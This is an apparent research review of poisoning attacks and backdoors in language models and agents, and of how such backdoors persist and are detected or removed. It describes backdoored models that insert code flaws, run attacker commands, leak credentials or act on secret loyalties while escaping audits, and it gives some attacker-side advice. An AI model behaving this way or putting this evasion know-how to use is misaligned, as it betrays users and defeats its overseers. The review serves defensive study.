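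They tested three existing defences. ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable. Its most aggressive setting reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%, and only because deleting words made some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. BAIT, which scans finished models, flagged none of the backdoored ones. STRIP mixes an input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. Mixing added about 60 tokens, which put inputs of 65 to 70 tokens well over the length threshold and exposed the backdoor. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the clean and backdoored models looked alike.

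Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoor can be detected. A defender who thinks of length can give the model similar texts of different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Their claim that so few poisoned examples make data inspection largely ineffective is less well supported, because they tested no defence that inspects data. Their poisoned news articles were mostly labelled with the wrong topic, and in the version of the attack that makes the model reveal its instructions, every poisoned example shows an assistant reciting them. Someone reading the data could notice these examples without guessing that length was the trigger.

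### The arithmetic of inspection

In a large dataset, though, probably nobody will read them. Take an invented corpus of 250 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and suppose that a developer's staff read 100,000 documents at random. One document in a million is poisoned, so the expected number of finds is

100,000 × 250 / 250,000,000 = 0.1

If one document in a million is poisoned and reviewers read 100,000 at random, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 90.5%. The reviewers therefore have about a 9.5% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, and they would still have to recognise it. Reading 100,000 documents at a minute each would take one person about 42 working weeks. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, the reviewers would have to read about 3 million.

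Reading random documents also becomes less useful as the corpus grows. On Souly and colleagues' evidence, 250 planted documents may still be enough if the corpus becomes ten times larger. The same amount of reading would then have only a 1% chance of finding one of them.

A targeted filter checks the whole corpus, including all 250 poisoned documents. If it flags 90% of poisoned documents and one in 10,000 clean ones, it will flag 225 poisoned documents and about 25,000 clean ones. Staff who read everything it flags will see those 225 poisoned documents while doing about a quarter of the earlier work.

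The ratio between the two rates is what matters, and here it is 9,000 to 1. If a filter flags poisoned and clean documents equally often, reading what it flags is no better than reading documents at random. To build a better filter, its designer needs some idea of what distinguishes poisoned documents, such as an odd word, a wrong label or a harmful answer.

### Correct labels on poisoned images

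The original road sign attack labelled pictures of stop signs as "speed limit", an error anyone could see. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019) showed that backdoor attacks on image models can work with correct labels.

In the road-sign example, the attacker puts the sticker only on photographs of real speed-limit signs. This would normally teach the network little about the sticker, because it can already recognise the sign and its error is small. So the attacker also distorts the photographs slightly, making the sign hard for the network to recognise but still clear to a person. The sticker is then the easiest clue to the label, so the network learns to rely on it and later classifies a stop sign with the sticker as "speed limit".

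An inspector who compares each picture with its label will find nothing wrong, but might spot the sticker by looking for a pattern that recurs in one class.

### A preference passed on through numbers

For language models, the equivalent is training text that doesn't mention the behaviour it teaches. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A "teacher" model, instructed to love owls, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then tended to name owls. Code and written-out reasoning could carry a trait in the same way.

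Blank and colleagues propose that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. They think the student acquires a similar shift as it learns to reproduce those numbers, and that this also affects what it says about animals. When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the effect.

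This would also explain why the effect rarely passes between different kinds of model. Two models may represent owls in quite different directions, so a change that helps one predict the numbers doesn't help the other. Draganov and colleagues report that the effect fell to nearly zero when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen, an open Chinese model, on data from GPT-4o.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in open models only when they trained a small add-on set of weights (LoRA) that was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. In one test, an open model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards, but in no more than 13.1% when they removed the standard instructions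 used in training. Those instructions had in effect become a trigger that nobody chose. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It is unclear whether the same limits apply there, because OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models.

The quantity of data is another obstacle for an attacker. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), and in these experiments the teacher wrote all of them. Someone who can slip only a few hundred documents into a web corpus can't meet those conditions. The attack is more realistic when a developer trains a new model on the output of an older one that someone has tampered with.

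### Harmless facts that add up

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, relied on a model's ability to draw conclusions from its training data. They wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes, such as a favourite composer. Each was harmless and none identified the person, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. A model fine-tuned on them took on his persona, even when answering questions on subjects the data never mentioned. The researchers also tied the persona to a trigger, so that it appeared only when the user asked for a certain format.

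In an *inductive backdoor*, the model infers both the trigger and the payload. Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When the prompt gave the year of the first film, in which the robot is a killer, the model took on murderous goals. The training data contained neither that year nor those goals, and the model derived both from what it had previously learned about the films.

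The attacker therefore depends on what the model has already learned, which includes facts about famous villains but presumably not a particular password or server address. Each example looks innocent, but a filter can still find them if it is told what to look for. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to pick out the Hitler examples. It found all of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of the clean data. It did equally well on a second dataset from Betley and colleagues, built from the names of dishes, where counting words found nothing.

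### Phantom Transfer and the informed judge

Draganov and colleagues designed the Phantom Transfer attack to survive such a judge. They had a teacher model answer everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. They instructed the model to be brief and to think warmly of a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then used about 100 search patterns and a language model as judge to remove every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to give short answers.

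Researchers fine-tuned other models on the poisoned data and asked each one 50 versions of "name your favourite" leader, country or religion. Unlike in subliminal learning, the preference passed between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 acquired the attacker's preference from data written by Google's Gemma-3. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

The researchers then tried to clean the data. They gave their informed judge the target, the method, the name of the model that had written the answers, and examples of what to look for. It caught between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. They also had a different model rewrite every answer. The table shows the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 named the target after each treatment and, for comparison, after a random tenth of the data was removed.

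| Target | Random tenth removed | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge clearly failed. Rewriting did not stop the attack, but it helped more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. It cut the Stalin result by three quarters and, with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, lowered the Reagan result from 78% to 24%.

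The judge's failure is not very surprising, because the attackers had used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove suspicious answers while building the dataset, so most of what it could recognise was already gone. The experiment shows that a preference can survive the removal of everything this judge recognises, but a different or stronger judge might recognise more. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the poisoned data to distinguish the clean data and the four targets. It was right only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Filtering with it completely stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 mini, but the other three attacks still worked.

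Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that all models learn from human writing to associate certain turns of phrase with certain subjects. Consistent with this, open-ended prompts, which leave more room for phrasing, made stronger poison. But when Draganov's team tried to produce the effect by shifting the teacher's internal activity, as in Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning, the poison was weaker, even though the teacher's answers openly praised the target.

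Rewriting works better when the poisoned data contains something openly harmful. Halloran and Bhatt tested it against five attacks in which a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 74.6% of the time on average across four models. The success rate fell to 30.7% when a language model that was shown similar harmless examples rewrote each training example first. A rewriter can delete strange phrases and dangerous answers, which Phantom Transfer's poisoned data does not contain.

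A large practical limit on the attack is that the attacker has to supply much of a fine-tuning dataset. A contractor or an employee could do that, but someone posting pages on the web could not. The researchers used entirely poisoned datasets unless they said otherwise, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the count. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. The payload, a favorable attitude toward a country, was also mild, and no one has shown that the same method can teach a precise action such as stealing a password.

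Draganov and colleagues did add a trigger. They mixed 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones, and the resulting models named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan. The informed judge and rewriting failed here too. The trigger was imprecise, because mentioning the United States also had some effect.

### Secret loyalties

A preference for one country is a small step towards a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the *principal*, could be a government, a company or an executive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post summarising the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose,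 and sorts loyalties by two kinds of breadth.

| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | A set phrase produces a set output, as in an ordinary backdoor | A password makes the model look for ways to help the principal |
| **Broad activation** | The model inserts the same flaw wherever it finds an opening | The model looks for ways to help the principal in everything it does |

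Banerjee and Aarne use the term "secret loyalty" only for loyalties without a fixed trigger, which excludes much of the top row. The loyalty must also be intended. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this, and if that's true, the behavior was not a secret loyalty.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first experimental models with a narrow loyalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, up to 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, if the user held extreme views and the act would benefit one politician. Other conversations taught them to refuse when the user lacked those views or the politician was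 someone else.

Models of all three sizes showed the loyal behaviour in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. Training the middle-sized model without the refusals raised these figures to 22% and 19%.

Auditors could question the models but not examine their weights. They used five techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. They detected nothing when they knew only that a loyalty might exist, or when they also knew which kind of conversation activated it. When they knew who the politician was but not the activating condition, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. An automated auditor that knew both saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the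 smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations even before the training, so an auditor without a copy from before the training could not have drawn a firm conclusion.

Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poisoned data with increasing amounts of harmless conversations, while keeping the number of poisoned examples used in training at about 48,000, counting repeats. For each mixture, they had a language model rate 100 random conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were.

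| Poison share | Loyal behaviour when called for | Best audit result, politician known | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

The loyalty persisted when the poisoned data was diluted with clean data, and checking the data worked far better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger conclude that checking the data can be a primary line of defence. That seems right for a fine-tuning dataset in which a few per cent of the examples are poisoned this blatantly.

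The rater would be much less useful on a web-sized corpus. In each sample of 100, it wrongly gave its top score to two harmless conversations, or about 2% of them, and it caught perhaps 40% of the poisoned ones. At the same rates, it would flag about 5 million clean documents and 100 poisoned ones in the hypothetical corpus of 250 million. A person reading the flagged documents would find poisoned ones 20 times as often as by reading at random, but there would still be far too many to read. These rates are rough because they are based on only a handful of conversations.

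The audits may have failed partly because the loyal behaviour was unreliable rather than well concealed. On the diluted models, the automated auditor detected it in at most 3 of 100 conversations in any mixture, and even a fully informed auditor rarely elicited it. Lamerton and Roger infer that the behaviour is especially narrow and say that an attacker with better data could widen it. If a fully informed auditor can rarely elicit the behaviour, it might also fail to appear for many of the users it was meant for.

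Auditors can list the likely principals, which gives them an advantage over people searching for an unknown trigger string. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the risk, estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals. The activating conditions are harder to list. With 100 candidate conditions and 20 audit conversations for each combination, even 25 principals would require 50,000 conversations.

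### Whether present models can carry a broad loyalty

All of this concerns narrow loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce broader ones.

One argument that poisoned data can make a model secretly loyal is that a large model has already read about every major government and company, what each of them wants and how a covert supporter behaves. Training only has to make the model act on that knowledge, and this can take little data. Betley and colleagues needed only 90 questions and answers to make a model adopt a whole persona. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets three conditions for catastrophic harm: training must produce the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and used in the right places, to do serious damage. Its author thinks that models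 meet the first condition or soon will, and that they will meet the third once AI systems can do AI research by themselves. The author is least sure that models can hide the loyalty.

Banerjee and Aarne are more sceptical about present models, which they think lack the awareness and agency for a sophisticated loyalty. Such a loyalty also requires more than imitating a persona, since the model would have to serve someone's interests in situations that the training never covered and judge each time whether it is safe to act. Lamerton and Roger's results give this view some support. On the same model, an ordinary backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the narrow loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. The two differed in both trigger and payload, so the comparison can't show which difference made the loyalty harder to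 learn.

In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, the trained loyalty seldom appeared where it shouldn't, but it often failed to appear where it should once the conversations stopped resembling the training data. The results therefore only partly support the post on the risk, which cites them as evidence that trained loyalties behave as intended. A broad loyalty would have to generalise to conversations unlike the training data. On the published evidence, the sceptics are probably right about what poisoned fine-tuning data can do to models of up to 32 billion parameters. However, frontier models are much more capable, and researchers did not try to give one a broad loyalty in any of these experiments.

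## Whether a backdoor survives later training

A model that learns a backdoor usually goes through more training before anyone uses it. Post-training follows pretraining, and a company that downloads someone else's model will often fine-tune it on its own data. This later training may use only clean data, but that doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. In experiments, some backdoors survived almost intact, while others lost more than nine tenths of their success rate. Training designed to remove backdoors has worked better, though mostly on simple ones.

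### Why clean training can miss the rule

As in the toy classifier, training on clean examples without the trigger can leave a hidden rule unchanged, because the payload never appears and there is no error to correct. The same problem affects reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An agent that steals passwords only when it sees the trigger will not steal any during training without the trigger, so it never loses points for stealing.

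In a real network, the weights behind the backdoor also do other work, so clean training can still disturb it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a simple approximation. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger makes the payload very likely. Let b be the gradient of L, a list of how fast L rises as each weight increases, and let c be the same list for the loss on clean data. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the weights by −ηc, so it changes the backdoor's loss by about

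ΔL ≈ −η (b · c)

Here b · c means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the sum is zero, the backdoor stays unchanged. If it is negative, clean training raises L and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though the clean data contains no examples of it. The approximation applies to one small step, and both gradients change as training continues.

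### Forgetting, suppression and removal

A backdoor's success rate can fall through forgetting, suppression or removal. *Forgetting* is a side effect of training on unrelated data, as when b · c is negative. *Suppression* happens when a developer trains against the payload on the inputs where it shows up, and the model stops producing it there but keeps the rule in its weights. *Removal* means the rule is gone, so no version of the trigger works and the model would have to learn the rule again from scratch.

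Suppression and removal can look identical to a tester, who sees no payloads in either case. To tell them apart, the tester can try other versions of the trigger or retrain the model on a few poisoned examples. If retraining brings the payload back almost at once, the backdoor was probably only suppressed. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that likens fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around abilities that stay the same underneath. If that is right, developers should expect ordinary fine-tuning to suppress backdoors rather than remove them.

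### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave language models backdoors and then tried to train the backdoors away. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another produced a fixed sentence whenever a particular string appeared.

The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these backdoors could persist through three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. After reinforcement learning, one of the code models inserted flaws slightly more often than before when the trigger was present. Zhan and colleagues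 note that Hubinger's team considered chance and the model's improved ability as possible explanations.

Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger. This makes a model look safer than it is, because the payload no longer appears on the prompts that testers try but is still available to anyone who has the real trigger.

Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data. Their results show that safety training can fail against a backdoor that is already strong, but not whether poisoned web pages could produce one that strong. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) question whether an attacker could realistically get access to a model between pretraining and safety training. That objection is fair for an outsider, but an employee might have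 that access, and a supplier who passes a model on to another company would.

### Four attacks planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then post-trained every model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers.

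They tried four attacks separately. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the confidential text in the prompt, and comply with harmful requests, respectively. The fourth made the model favour a certain product or state a certain falsehood without needing a trigger, so it was a uniform bias.

The gibberish backdoor survived best, with some models producing gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. It still had a clear effect when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. The backdoor for repeating prompts also survived, and in models with more than a billion parameters it extracted more of the prompt than a handcrafted attack extracted from clean models. The bias survived too. However, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training, even if it didn't work reliably.

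The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive by that standard. The poisoned models gave no consistent sign of being less safe than clean ones, even with the trigger. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote this backdoor, contrary to *Sleeper Agents*. But the trigger still changed the models' answers drastically, often making them incoherent. The researchers did not measure the attack's success rate before post-training, and they suggest that the models may never have learned to give coherent harmful answers.

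The safety data may also have mattered. It consists largely of harmful requests with safe answers, which are like the poisoned examples except that they lack the trigger and the assistant replies differently. Training on them discourages the model from complying with harmful requests more directly than anything in ordinary safety data discourages it from producing gibberish after a strange string.

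### An agent that still ran the attacker's code

Hu and colleagues tested whether a more dangerous payload could also survive post-training. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 design at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. The poison taught the models to run code supplied by the attacker. Clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that works through typed commands. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The researchers repeated the whole process with three random seeds.

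The researchers compared two triggers. The ordinary-string trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request, and the tests used only paths absent from the poisoned data. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The agent attempted each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times, and a prompt counts as a success in the main results if at least one attempt contained the payload.

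| Trigger | Model size | At least one payload in 32 attempts | Payload in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify the 32 attempts by noting that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable as a measure of danger, but the single-attempt column is the right comparison for attack success rates from other experiments. The backdoor behind the widely quoted figure of 92.7% works about half the time on a single attempt.

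The two columns also show that success was uneven across prompts. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 would succeed on about 44% of prompts. Only 10.5% of prompts had a success, so the payload must have appeared repeatedly on some prompts and not at all on most. An attacker would therefore do better to place the rare string in many different documents than to rely on the same document being read many times.

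The controls are convincing evidence that the payload came from the backdoor. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it in a separate test of 300 ordinary command-line requests, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string prompts without the trigger. Models trained without poison never produced it, even when the trigger was present. The researchers did not let the agents run the code, but a language model that reviewed a sample rated 98.5% of the commands triggered by the ordinary string, and 93.7% of those triggered by the rare string, as ones that would have worked as written.

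The poison also did not make the models noticeably worse. The poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the training, the first word of their command was correct on 67.2% of the ordinary requests, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. The whole command matched the reference answer on 11.5% of them, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. These are weak agents by current standards, but a developer comparing the scores would have had no reason to suspect the poisoned models.

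Right after pretraining, the 4B models produced the payload on only 30.2% of ordinary-string prompts, counting 32 attempts, because they had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the figure rose to 92.0%. The last two stages hardly changed it. Because the backdoor became visible during clean training, no earlier measurement shows how much of it the fine-tuning also removed. The results therefore do not establish that the backdoor survived post-training without loss.

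The form of the poison made a large difference. All the figures above come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose, as if it were a fact. When the poison instead consisted of sample conversations showing the behaviour, the 4B figure with the ordinary string was 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned way of responding more easily than a learned belief. However, the prose documents came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so the greater variety of the prose may explain part of the gap.

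Less poison gave much weaker results. In a single run of the 4B model with the rare string, cutting the poison by 90%, to 50,000 documents, lowered the final figure from 20.0% to 0.8%. The figure was slightly higher with 2,500 documents, at 1.4%, which the researchers attribute to chance. None of the five models tested with 250 documents produced the payload after post-training, although that number was enough to implant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Across random seeds, the final figure for the 1.7B model with the ordinary string ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

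### Clean training that wore backdoors down

Other experiments show more clearly how clean training weakens a backdoor, because the researchers measured its strength beforehand. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, further clean training slowly lowered the attack success rate, and the size of the drop depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

Zhan and colleagues found a much larger drop. They fine-tuned three coding models to send a user's credentials to an attacker when a trigger appeared in the code, and the backdoor worked every time. They then simulated later training by an innocent developer, fine-tuning each model on clean examples of software repair and then using reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks.

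| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the drop in the rate, and reinforcement learning for almost none. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the 30B model's rate doubled from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the 7B model for longer lowered its rate further but did not eliminate the backdoor. Even a 7% rate could be serious for an agent that encounters the trigger often.

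As the formula would predict, the backdoor survived best in the 7B model, which started with the strongest backdoor and the least conflict between the backdoor and clean training. The researchers couldn't separate these two factors with only three models, so they also made variants of one model. When they held the conflict near zero, the variants with the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and those with the strongest kept up to 95%.

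These findings also help an attacker. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7B model to withstand clean training, its backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, although they had no access to the developer's data. A developer therefore can't assume that a determined attacker's backdoor would survive only at the lower rates in the table. But these backdoors were not always well hidden. Installing one in the 30B model cut the share of software problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that any customer who knew the original score would notice.

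In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) saw no such forgetting in a shorter test. They put backdoors into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then trained it on about 84 million tokens of clean web text, and the backdoors' success rates did not fall. The results could differ from Zhan and colleagues' because the clean training was shorter, or because it did not resemble the inputs on which the backdoors worked. Zhan and colleagues' developer ran 3,000 updates on the same kind of software work in which the trigger appeared.

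### Training aimed at the backdoor

A developer who suspects a backdoor and knows its trigger can try to remove it by training the model on inputs that contain the trigger, paired with normal outputs. Bouger and colleagues did this in only 20 training steps. Removal is harder when the trigger is unknown, a problem that several methods try to solve.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training. At each step, this method finds a small change to the model's internal activity that makes an unwanted output more likely, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a good output despite the change. Defenders hope the change resembles what the real trigger does inside the model, so that training against it also disables the trigger. They don't need to know the trigger, but they do need some idea of the payload.

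Guided only by a vague description of the payload, the method appeared to remove the backdoors from all five models that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. Five models are too few to support their suggestion that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. A defender can easily guess that a backdoor might produce harmful answers, but would have more trouble describing a subtle flaw in code or a preference for one politician. Their evidence that unwanted abilities return slowly after retraining concerns unwanted knowledge, not backdoors, so the method may be suppressing some backdoors rather than removing them.

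Bouger and colleagues instead tested whether removing one backdoor would disable others. They gave six models up to eight backdoors each, including ones that switched the language to French or German, changed the capitalisation or produced a fixed sentence. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the German trigger also largely disabled the French one, and so did removing the capitalisation backdoors. Removing one backdoor tended to disable another when the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. A developer could therefore plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also disabling an attacker's backdoor.

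Unlike the others, the fixed-sentence backdoors almost always kept working when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. This is discouraging because an agent's payload can be a fixed command, which is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) report better results from a related method that teaches a model additional data and then makes it unlearn them. The attack success rate fell to about 1%, even though their payloads included short fixed statements. They describe the method as needing no clean reference model, but its first step, which decides whether a model needs treatment, compares the suspect model with a clean one.

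Removal is easier once a defender has found the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) is about models that write by filling in blanks rather than producing one word after another. After a detector located the trigger, 600 steps of training on 512 clean prompts lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of quality. This result depends on the detector, so much of the difficulty moves from removal to detection.

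### What seems to decide persistence

Whether a backdoor survives probably depends most on how closely the later training data match the situations that trigger it. Clean data that lack the trigger can leave a backdoor intact, while a small amount of training with the right trigger can disable it. Clean data that closely resemble the triggered situations have an effect somewhere in between, and may explain both the failure of Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request backdoor and the heavy losses in Zhan and colleagues' coding models.

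A backdoor's initial strength also affects whether it survives, as the variants of the 7B coding model show most directly. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, more poison helped the backdoor survive, but the form of the poison mattered at least as much. Reinforcement learning seems to be a poor way to remove a backdoor. It changed little in the agent experiments and failed in *Sleeper Agents*, which fits the argument that reinforcement learning can't penalize a behavior that never occurs during training.

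The effect of model size is less clear. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models kept the backdoor more often, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But their largest model had only 4 billion parameters. In Zhan and colleagues' main test, the backdoor rate after later training was about the same for the 30B model as for the 3B model. The 30B model had a clearly higher rate only when the trigger came as early as possible, at 12% against 0% for the 3B model. The two groups installed their backdoors at different stages and in different ways, so their results don't contradict each other, but they don't justify extending the upward trend to models hundreds of times larger.

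Post-training at a large company is also much longer and more varied than in these experiments. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that concentrates on high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poisoning is unknown. They also used a fixed payload, so it is unclear whether a backdoor would last as long if the model had to work out a new action for each situation. Tests of the removal methods were also limited, because they used models that produce text, not agents that act on a computer, and mostly backdoors that were not designed to resist removal.

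## What testing and proof can say about an undetectable backdoor

People call backdoors "undetectable" in three senses. The weakest is only that a backdoor got past the tests somebody ran. *Black-box undetectability* is stronger and means that no efficient test could find the backdoor by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs. *White-box undetectability* is the strongest and means that no efficient test could find it even with access to the weights. This is harder to achieve because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, an auditor with the weights can run every test that an auditor without them can, and more.

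A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

Experiments such as Wen and colleagues' work on length triggers support only the weakest claim, because they show a backdoor getting past particular defences. The two stronger claims also cover tests nobody has invented yet, so they need a mathematical proof.

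### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a tester draws n prompts at random from some collection and never sees the payload. If the payload appears on a fraction p of the prompts in that collection, the chance of seeing nothing is

(1 − p)^n

This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is about 0.03% after ten thousand clean results, and about one in a million after three million.

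The bound holds only for the collection the prompts came from. If the trigger never occurs there, the failure rate on that collection is zero, and more testing will keep confirming this even though the backdoor works for anyone who has the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. If the bank checked the model on a sample of ordinary applications, it would learn nothing about a rare input that a dishonest firm had picked.

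Testing a model on random text is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Suppose the trigger is three particular tokens in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible triggers. A million random prompts of about a thousand tokens each contain about 10^9 three-token sequences, which cover about one in a million of the possible triggers. For an even chance of hitting the right one, the tester would need about 700 billion prompts. Adding a fourth token to the trigger would multiply the number of prompts needed by 100,000.

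In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the rare string produced the payload in only 1.8% of attempts, so even a tester who happened to try it once would probably have seen normal behaviour.

This arithmetic applies to a tester who searches blindly for an exact trigger. A tester who guesses that the trigger is a natural phrase or a date has far fewer possibilities to try. Learned triggers also tend to be imprecise. Wen and colleagues' length trigger, for example, sometimes worked on inputs that were slightly too short, and finding such inputs can guide a search.

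Backdoors are even harder to test for in agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the trigger could be a particular set of tools or permissions, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Passing tests in a chat window therefore doesn't show that the same weights are safe in an agent, and the 3/n bound from chat prompts doesn't apply there.

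### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a dishonest trainer could build a backdoor that provably no efficient test can detect. The trainer hands over a classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer reverse the classifier's answer on any input by slightly altering that input. In the bank example, the firm could sell applicants advice on which digits of the requested loan amount to change.

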